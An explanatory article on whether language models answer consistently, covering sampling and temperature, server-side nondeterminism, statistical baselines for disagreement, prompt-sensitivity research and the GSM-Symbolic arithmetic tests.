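# Self-consistency of language models: changing answers, self-review and the question of belief

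## How a language model produces an answer and what consistency means

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their answer to a question may change when someone repeats the question, rewords it, alters a number in it, asks the model to check its work, or objects to the first reply. A model is self-consistent if its answers agree across repeats, rewordings and reviews, and across questions whose answers depend on one another. Self-consistency matters in practice because an unstable answer is a poor basis for a decision, and it also bears on the philosophical dispute about whether such systems have beliefs. Both issues require some knowledge of how a model produces an answer, because part of the variation arises in the step that turns probabilities into text.

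### From tokens to an answer

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text and code. They then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this further training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The context is everything the model processes at a given step: the prompt, any hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, and the part of the reply that already exists.

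For every token in the vocabulary, the network computes a score zᵢ for how well that token would continue the context. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the model is to choose a token other than the most probable one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variability in AI systems, gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The columns below use the same scores at different temperatures.

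| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 the toy system would escalate the case about one time in five. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software that offers that setting usually switches to greedy decoding. The chosen token joins the context, the network computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. A different draw early in a reply can therefore change everything after it.

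The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of draws whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two copies of a model with the same seed, context and arithmetic will produce the same tokens, even when sampling. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable without changing the probabilities, so identical outputs from such a setup are no evidence that the network put most of its probability on one answer.

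Many replies contain a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. The model writes 3 + 2 = 5 before it states the answer. It produces these steps as ordinary tokens, through the same cycle of scoring and picking. Many chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. These sums, one for each possible final answer to a fixed prompt, make up the answer distribution.

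Such a sum has too many terms to compute directly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of only 20 tokens. Researchers instead sample a number of replies and use the share that give a particular answer to estimate its probability. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate from 40 replies has a standard error of about 0.07.

Greedy decoding does not always return the most probable answer either. Suppose a model can begin a problem in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the most likely opening leads to the answer 14 while the other two lead to 18. Greedy decoding returns 14 every time, although 18 has a probability of 0.6. Wang and colleagues introduced a method called "self-consistency", which samples several chains of thought and keeps the most frequent answer. "Majority voting over samples" is a clearer name, because the vote can produce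 the same winner each time even when the sampled answers disagree badly.

Counting answers also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. "Five", "5" and "there are five cars" are different strings that give the same answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which compares scoring methods on seven models, attributes part of the instability reported in earlier research to rigid answer matching, which scores a correct synonym as a different and wrong answer.

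### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

On public services, the same prompt often gives different outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. This happens because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

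*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by Horace He that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that varying batch sizes are the main reason this rounding produces different scores for the same prompt. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers up. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores a minute later, and where two tokens are nearly tied, a slight difference is enough to change which one ranks first. A common explanation combined the rounding with the unpredictable order in which the parallel processors on a graphics chip finish their work, but the calculations in a typical language model do not depend on which processor finishes first.

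To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0. He got 80 different texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference changed the wording but not the fact, and the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of the number of distinct answers. When He replaced the standard routines with ones whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The replacements were slower. On a smaller model, a test load that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

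*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem and that no fundamental limit prevents it, but most users cannot apply the remedy themselves. Hardware also affects the rounding, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which tests greedy decoding under 12 runtime configurations, notes that such factors are often beyond a user's control. Rounding differences may also affect sampling at temperatures above 0, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities themselves. Variation at temperature 0 therefore comes largely from the servers, and it is informative about the trained network only where it exposes a near-tie between tokens.

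### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

A consistent model can still be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model repeats. They took the greedy answer to each question, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted an error as consistent when all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. On a set of science questions, larger models from the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones did, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The models date from 2024 and the frequencies may have changed since, but the distinction between consistent and inconsistent errors does not depend on them. It matters in practice because detectors that treat agreement among samples as a sign of truth performed at or below chance on many of the consistent errors.

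An inconsistent model may also be right more often than a consistent one. If a model answers each question in a set correctly with probability 0.8, its expected accuracy is 80%, but it will often give different answers when asked the same question again. Another model might never change its answers and be right on only half of the questions.

Calibration, a third property, is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Such a model can give the same answer to each question every time, as long as it gets the right share of questions wrong. A model that states 99% confidence in an answer and gives a different one on the next draw is inconsistent, whatever its overall record. Stated confidence and the frequency of an answer in repeated draws are separate measurements, and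 the sampling procedure does not force them to match.

### How much disagreement repetition alone produces

Suppose a model answers a question with A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. Two independent draws from the same prompt agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they disagree 46% of the time even though the wording has not changed. If an experimenter rewords the question, draws one answer to each version and finds 46% disagreement over many trials, the result is no evidence that wording matters. If the new wording swaps the probabilities of A and B, disagreement rises to 71%, and the 25 points above the baseline are the effect of the rewording.

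The comparison can also miss a real change. If a rewording makes the model answer A every time, the two versions disagree only 30% of the time, which is below the baseline even though the answer distribution has changed a good deal. Repeating both versions and averaging their rates of self-disagreement corrects for this. The original wording disagrees with itself 46% of the time and the new one never does, so the average is 23%, and the observed 30% exceeds it by 7 points. In general, disagreement between two versions exceeds this average by half the sum of the squared differences in their answer probabilities, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

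The baseline also depends on the temperature. If the answers in the example are single tokens and the probabilities hold at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Repeat disagreement then drops from 46% to 17%, even though the network is unchanged. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, apply this reasoning to models that grade text, sending each item to a model twice in each of two wordings. On 250 statements that the models had to mark as factually correct or not, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself 99.0% of the time on the repeated prompt and 96.0% across wordings, a small gap that chance does not easily explain. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with itself only 90.4% of the time across wordings, but it also reached only 92.2% on the repeated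 prompt, and chance could produce a gap of 1.8 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that a model that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so its gap may be small for that reason alone. They do not interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%.

A claim that a particular detail of a prompt affects the answer needs a further baseline, which is how often the answer changes when the prompt is reworded but that detail stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased a single sentence and kept the gender the same, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without this comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

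### Four comparisons

Four different comparisons are called consistency, and the car-park problem can illustrate them. The first is to send the identical prompt twice. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, call disagreement between the answers randomness inconsistency, and it reflects the answer distribution, the temperature and the servers. The second is to keep the question but change the words, for example by asking how many vehicles are in a lot after two join the three already parked. If the answer changes, Ahn and Yin call this paraphrase inconsistency. Measuring it requires the repeat baseline, because the answer might also have changed if the original prompt had been sent again.

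Changing the numbers to 4 cars and 7 arrivals makes a different question of the same form. The right answer is now 11, so a model that still answered 5 would be stable in a useless sense. The model should be right equally often on both versions, so the comparison is between rates of correct answers. Logic or the rules of probability can also make the answer to one question constrain the answer to another, and coherence means that the answers satisfy those constraints.

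Finally, a user may ask the model to check its answer or tell it that the answer is wrong. The question is the same, but the context now also contains the first answer and the user's reply. A changed answer is not necessarily a fault, because the model may be correcting a mistake or responding to new information in the user's objection. Judging the change requires knowing which answer was right and what the user added.

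A person who believes that the car park holds five cars will normally give that number each time someone asks, however the question is phrased, and will not drop it just because the listener looks doubtful. Language models are often less consistent, and how much less depends on the model, the question and the settings. Would a system that believed its answer give it every time?

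## Answers that change when the question is reworded

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. Published estimates range from about 3% of answers changing to accuracy gaps of 76 percentage points. The estimates vary so much partly because researchers tested different models, and partly because they changed the prompts and scored the replies in different ways.

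### When two prompts ask the same question

Any measurement of prompt sensitivity depends on a judgement that two prompts mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as phrases, sentences or longer texts that mean the same thing even if their wording and grammar differ. Its examples show that this can depend on context. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is not a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can report the same event, but they may mean different things to someone who dislikes chihuahuas and likes other dogs.

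Two questions can be treated as equivalent if every correct reply to one would also be a correct reply to the other, given the context. Reordering the words of "What is the capital of Australia?" meets this test, but changing the answer format may not. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked four models whether an event in a story had changed a character's belief, first with the options yes and no and then with a third option for uncertainty. On stories with a cue meant to change the belief, the share of replies that reported a change fell from 76.7% to 59.2% when the third option was added. A model that switches from "yes" to "uncertain" has not contradicted itself, because the longer list allows a reply that the shorter one excluded. Relabelling the options from letters to numbers allows no new reply, so a change of answer there counts as prompt sensitivity.

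Swapping the order in which a prompt mentions two rivers doesn't change the question, but asking which is shorter instead of which is longer does. A model that answers "the Nile" to both the longer and the shorter question is inconsistent, even though its reply stayed the same. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for the higher and the lower of two items, in both orders, on attributes such as river length and city population. Order of mention had a stronger effect than the other two surface cues they examined, the fame of the items and their association with words such as "longest". Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

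Changing the verb in a user's statement can change its meaning without changing the correct answer to a question about it. "I suppose that X" expresses more doubt than "I am certain that X", so the two are not paraphrases. But if the user follows the first with "Do I suppose that X?" or the second with "Am I certain that X?", the correct answer is yes in both cases, so a model's accuracy should not depend on the verb.

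### The early measurements

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. Each pattern has a gap for the model to fill, and the patterns for one kind of fact are different wordings of the same query. Consistency was poor in every model tested, though it varied considerably between kinds of fact. These models completed sentences and had no training in answering users' questions.

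Researchers later turned to models that follow instructions. Sadrieh (2026) recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread in 2023, a method that changes only formatting details such as separators, capitalization and spacing. They found differences of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of instructions instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of 6.5 million evaluated instances, and found that a different paraphrase could change which of two models scored higher, so a comparison based on one wording may pick the wrong model.

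Evidence was mixed on whether larger models are steadier. Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues, who found that the spread of scores across prompts was slightly wider for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). The larger model scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best. By contrast, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text and three structured formats by He and colleagues (2024), in which more capable models were less sensitive to format, though still affected by it.

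Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models on 8,000 questions about values, covering more than 300 topics. Models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered relatively consistently across paraphrases. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

### Artefacts of scoring and of rewording

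A scoring method can make a model look sensitive to rewording even when its answer stays the same. Besides rigid answer matching, *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises log-likelihood scoring, which takes as the answer whichever listed option the model rates most probable as the next piece of text, without having the model write a reply. Suppose one template makes the model likely to begin its reply with "The correct option is". The option letters then have little probability at the first position, and their ranking there may be a poor guide to which option the full reply would have named.

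The study tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 templates each, and used another language model to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics, where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference, which supports the claim that bad scoring was the problem elsewhere.

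These figures describe average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. If one wording gets questions 1 to 80 of a hundred right and another gets questions 11 to 90 right, both score 80%, but they differ on 20 questions. There are signs of this in the paper's own human check, in which annotators marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The share was 88% on short factual questions and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The scoring objection therefore accounts for many of the large gaps in accuracy, but correctness still varied with the template for more than a quarter of the questions.

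Careless rewording can also make models look less consistent than they are. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaced medical terms with synonyms and rearranged sentences in medical exam questions. The models often handled new words but failed on new sentence structures. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a smoker with a barrel chest as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but changed its diagnosis to fluid in the lungs when the case description was reordered. The study used automatic similarity scores to check that the meaning stayed the same, yet one of its sample substitutions replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". An answer may change after such an edit because the question's meaning has changed. The study appeared in June 2026 but tested models that are several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

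### Which answers change

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, address both problems. They used language models to check that each rewording asked the same question, and human annotators agreed with that check on 97–98% of pairs. They then estimated each question's "accessibility," the probability that a model correctly answers a randomly chosen equivalent wording. If the model answers six of eight wordings correctly, the estimate is 0.75.

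Two models with the same average accessibility can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one model answers half of all questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while another answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 0.5. If a user tries five random wordings of one question, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 50% with the first model and 97% with the second. The chance that all five answers are correct is still 50% with the first model but only 3% with the second. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages and found that requiring one correct answer and requiring all correct answers ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of pairs.

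The share of questions on which a model succeeded with some wordings and failed with others varied widely by subject. For the median model it was 55% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. On mathematics and on requests to use software tools it was between 20% and 24%. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, but most models failed most of those questions however they were worded, so the low figure doesn't show that their answers were stable. These shares are also higher than the rate at which two wordings would disagree, because a single failure among several wordings is enough to count a question. A model that succeeds with probability 0.95 on each of eight wordings, independently, will fail at least once on 34% of questions.

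Random variation between samples does not account for the effect. A separate test compared answers to different wordings of a question with repeated answers to one wording, using four models. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, the answers differed in correctness more often when the wording changed. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, they differed 6.6% of the time on repeats and 17.2% of the time across wordings. The measure covers only correctness, so a switch from one wrong answer to another does not count.

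Sadrieh found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, which suggests that users could not simply learn which wordings are better. On average, 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing helped on one example and hurt on another, beyond any overall advantage it had. The share exceeded 70% on two language tasks, one about whether a statement follows from a text and one about whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while answers change, because the gains and losses largely cancel in the average.

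### Opinions and advice

Opinions have no answer key, so consistency has to be measured by comparing a model's answers with each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 policy statements in controlled ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by making a sentence passive or starting it with "It is ... that". Others reversed the meaning, so a consistent model had to switch between agreeing and disagreeing. Four open models rated each version 30 times on a seven-point scale. In the two Gemma models, rewrites that kept the meaning moved the rating by about 0.5 to 1.2 points, while sampling alone moved it by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Ratings of different statements differed by 1.6 to 2.3 points, so the policy itself still mattered most.

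Between 0% and 27% of stances flipped to the wrong side, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. Larger models flipped less often. But the calculation leaves out statements on which a model had no clear leaning in at least one version. Gemma 3 12B had a clear leaning in only slightly more than half of cases, while the 4B model had one in nearly all, so some of the larger models' advantage may come from more neutral replies.

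Small shifts in individual answers can also add up. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) paraphrased a political questionnaire with 62 items. The models' answers to the original and the paraphrase correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, but in English the overall economic score of four of the five models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Shifting every answer by the same amount changes the total score but not the correlation.

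Some rewordings keep the facts but add a hint. A treatment that saves 90 of 100 patients also loses 10, and people, too, respond differently to the two descriptions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions in which the same probabilities were framed as gains or as losses. The category of advice changed in 36.8% of matched pairs, well above the variation between repeats. The figure was 34.2% when the researchers replaced their fixed templates with conversational versions, so the effect did not depend on one phrasing of the frame. Similarly, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that loaded terms favoured by one side of a political dispute shifted the stance of ten models towards that side. The shift was about 1.6 times as large in multiple choice as in free text. A reader could reasonably take such terms as information about what the user thinks,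 so a changed answer in these cases is weaker evidence of inconsistency than one that changes when a sentence is put in the passive voice.

Paraphrasing sometimes has no visible effect on a model's answer even where changing the content does. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as whether to move a dog standing safely in shallow water or rescue an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Three Qwen models often reasoned that living beings come before property. Deleting that principle from the written reasoning made the models choose the person or animal less often, by roughly 10 to 15 points, but paraphrasing it did not.

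### Users' beliefs and the verbs that express them

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" They used 500 true and 500 false claims for X and substituted 18 expressions for "believe". The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the correct answer was always yes.

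Average accuracy with "believe" was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false claims. Numerical confidence had little effect up to 80%, but at "100% confident" the five largest models lost between 18 and 48 points on false claims.

Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to task confusion: the models answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. In a sample of written reasoning, 43% of the chains checked the claim. On false claims, these chains reached the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Harder prompts could explain this difference, so the researchers also changed the instructions. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%,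 and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%. The reversed gap for "seriously doubt" fits this explanation, because a model that checks a false claim and rejects it will tend to agree that the user doubts it.

The models could therefore do the task, but the wording affected which question they answered. Answers that change for this reason are poor evidence that a model has no settled view on X. If anything, they suggest that its view on X interfered with its answer.

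### A proposed mechanism

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how equivalent prompts come to have different answer probabilities. A network represents a prompt as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and transforms it layer by layer until the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability of the correct answer token y. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

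log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇log π records how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. A difference of 0.69 on the left means that one wording makes the correct token twice as probable as the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a product of this kind cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

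|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either length were close to zero, the model would have to give y almost the same probability under both prompts. Liu and Chu measured both lengths in Llama 3.2 3B on school science questions. The gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly zero to about 70, and the upper bound rose with it. They contrast this with an image classifier, which moves its representations of same-class images closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models spread paraphrases apart and so have to learn each phrasing separately. To test this, they made the two hidden states identical at a chosen layer, and prompt sensitivity fell.

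The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a high value doesn't show that the difference is large. Liu and Chu report that the bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which suggests that it is informative. The approximation is less secure, since it holds only for neighbouring states and a distance of 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. The classifier's distances are between vectors scaled to length one, which can be at most 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and some of the growth may reflect longer vectors rather than a wider separation in direction. The intervention is better evidence that differences in the hidden state carry the effect, although removing a difference that later layers depend on was likely to reduce the effect. The largest model Liu and Chu tested has 4 billion parameters.

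### Training against prompt sensitivity

Ordinary training to follow instructions appears to make models less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), almost all instruction-trained models were less sensitive on ARC than the models they were built from, and adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity in every model. Sadrieh, however, concludes from a review of earlier work that instruction training mainly raises average performance and leaves most of the sensitivity.

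The simplest additional remedy is to show the model each training example in several phrasings with the same correct answer. A consistency penalty goes further and adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on the correct answer + λ × D(P₁, P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the output probabilities under two phrasings, D measures the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The PPCL method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for D, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The first term is necessary because the second would not penalize a model that gave the same wrong answer to both phrasings. Another method, CoIN, moves the hidden states of equivalent phrasings closer together, similar to the clustering that Liu and Chu find missing.

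Sadrieh compared these approaches on four models. Training on paraphrases raised average accuracy most, but none of the three approaches reliably reduced variation on individual examples. The benefits of the two added objectives, PPCL and CoIN, did not transfer to test data that differed from the training data. PPCL enforced agreement only on material like its training set, and CoIN mistakenly brought together examples with the same label instead of phrasings with the same meaning.

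Sadrieh traces part of the difficulty to conflict between phrasings during training. Each phrasing implies a small adjustment to every parameter, and for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings implied adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their total. His method Prompt-TIES discards the smallest adjustments, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the adjustments in that direction. Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training could change all of a model's parameters, these methods nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy.

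### Evidence from current models

Current large models are fairly steady on simple factual judgements. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7's agreement was three points lower when prompts were reworded than when they were repeated. *Large language model-generated patterns for epidemiological modeling* (2026) used two wordings to ask models about the direction of the relation between 32 pairs of variables, such as homelessness and ways of taking drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed one answer, from "decrease" to "uncertain", and DeepSeek v3.2 changed one from "decrease" to "increase". GPT-OSS-120B changed four. With so few pairs, a single changed answer is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 16%.

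The 2026 evidence on mathematics, exam questions and tool use comes mostly from open models and smaller closed ones. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Mini had nearly the same average accessibility on tool use as the tiny Qwen3 1.7B, but led it by 9.6 points when a model had to succeed on all five wordings. They tested extended reasoning, a long chain of thought before the answer, only on Qwen3 models. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points on average and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording by 10.9 points, so longer reasoning does not reliably reduce sensitivity to wording. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics from 90% to 70% even when it wrote out its steps.

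Rewording has larger effects on advice and political opinions, and *Framing the Narrative* included three closed models. But the largest shifts come from frames and loaded terms, and the controlled evidence on neutral rewording of opinions comes from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, so their work does not show how verbs affect the way those models handle users' false beliefs. None of these studies reports how often a plain paraphrase changes the largest closed models' answers to difficult mathematics or exam questions when the models reason at length.

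## Answers that change when numbers or irrelevant details change

A model that solves the car-park problem and then gets it wrong with new numbers has not contradicted itself, because the new numbers make it a different question. The mistake is evidence about how the model reached its first answer, 5 cars. It may have used a method that works for any two numbers, or reproduced a sum that was common in its training data. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to 10 × 10 can be sure that 7 × 8 is 56 and still be unable to work out 17 × 18. The child lacks a general method, but their beliefs about 7 × 8 are consistent.

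Unlike changing the numbers, which tests generality, adding a detail tests consistency, provided that the detail really is irrelevant. If one of the two arriving cars is red, the correct answer is still 5, so a model that answers 5 without the detail and 4 with it has given two answers that cannot both be right.

### The GSM-Symbolic tests

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that require only basic arithmetic. Because it is widely used, some of its questions may have entered the training data of later models, and a high score may partly reflect memory. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) examined this in *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 of the test questions into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a whole number of toys.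 They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the 100-question set.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, mostly open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt contained eight worked examples. Decoding was greedy except for the two o1 models, whose interface did not allow it.

Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores across the sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a possible sign that the originals had leaked into the training data. When only the names changed, scores varied less and their average stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers widened the spread and lowered the average, and changing both names and numbers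 lowered the average further.

Two more tests altered the problems themselves. In one, the researchers added clauses that affected the answer. A typical problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, which comes to $31. Adding two clauses, a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills above $10, brings the cost to $18. In the other test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause meant to make no difference. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

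| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points below its original result when the irrelevant clause was added. Including eight worked variants of the same question in the prompt, all without the clause, did little to help the stronger open models, although some weaker ones improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were probably incapable of genuine logical reasoning, which they define as taking logical steps towards a novel goal. They suggested that the models instead match a question to similar ones in their training data and copy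 the steps.

The results with more relevant clauses are hard to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster and faster as clauses are added, while the number of steps grows steadily. If every step carried the same risk of error, each new step would reduce accuracy slightly less than the last, because fewer correct solutions would remain. The accelerating decline therefore shows that something besides the number of steps matters, but price thresholds and conditional discounts may simply be harder than the earlier steps. The decline is absent in o1-preview.

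### How much spread chance alone would produce

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argue that the variation between sets is no surprise. Even with greedy decoding, the template draws its names and numbers at random, and some draws are harder than others. If the model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, the number of correct answers in a set of N questions follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes tosses of a biased coin:

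standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p))

At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard deviation of a score due to chance is √16, or 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores differ by about 4.5 standard deviations on average, so scores on 50 sets would span about 18 points by chance. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%, and its scores spanned only a little over 12 points.

The figure of 18 points assumes that all the questions are equally difficult, and unequal difficulty lowers it. Suppose a model always solves 60 of the templates and solves the other 40 half the time. Its average is still 80%, but only the 40 uncertain templates add to the spread, so the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.2 points, and 50 sets would span about 14. A model that always solved 80 templates and never solved the other 20 would have no spread. The actual standard deviation for Gemma2-9B was 3.0 points,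 close to the first case, so the model seems to solve many templates whatever the numbers and others only with some numbers.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they view reasoning differently. A pupil who can do only primary-school problems will score 50% on a test that mixes them equally with secondary-school problems, but does not have a 50% chance of getting each question right. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understood a problem would likewise solve all its variants, apart from very rare slips, so any spread in results is already evidence against understanding. They show that Gemma2-9B sometimes solves a problem but fails it when only the names are changed.

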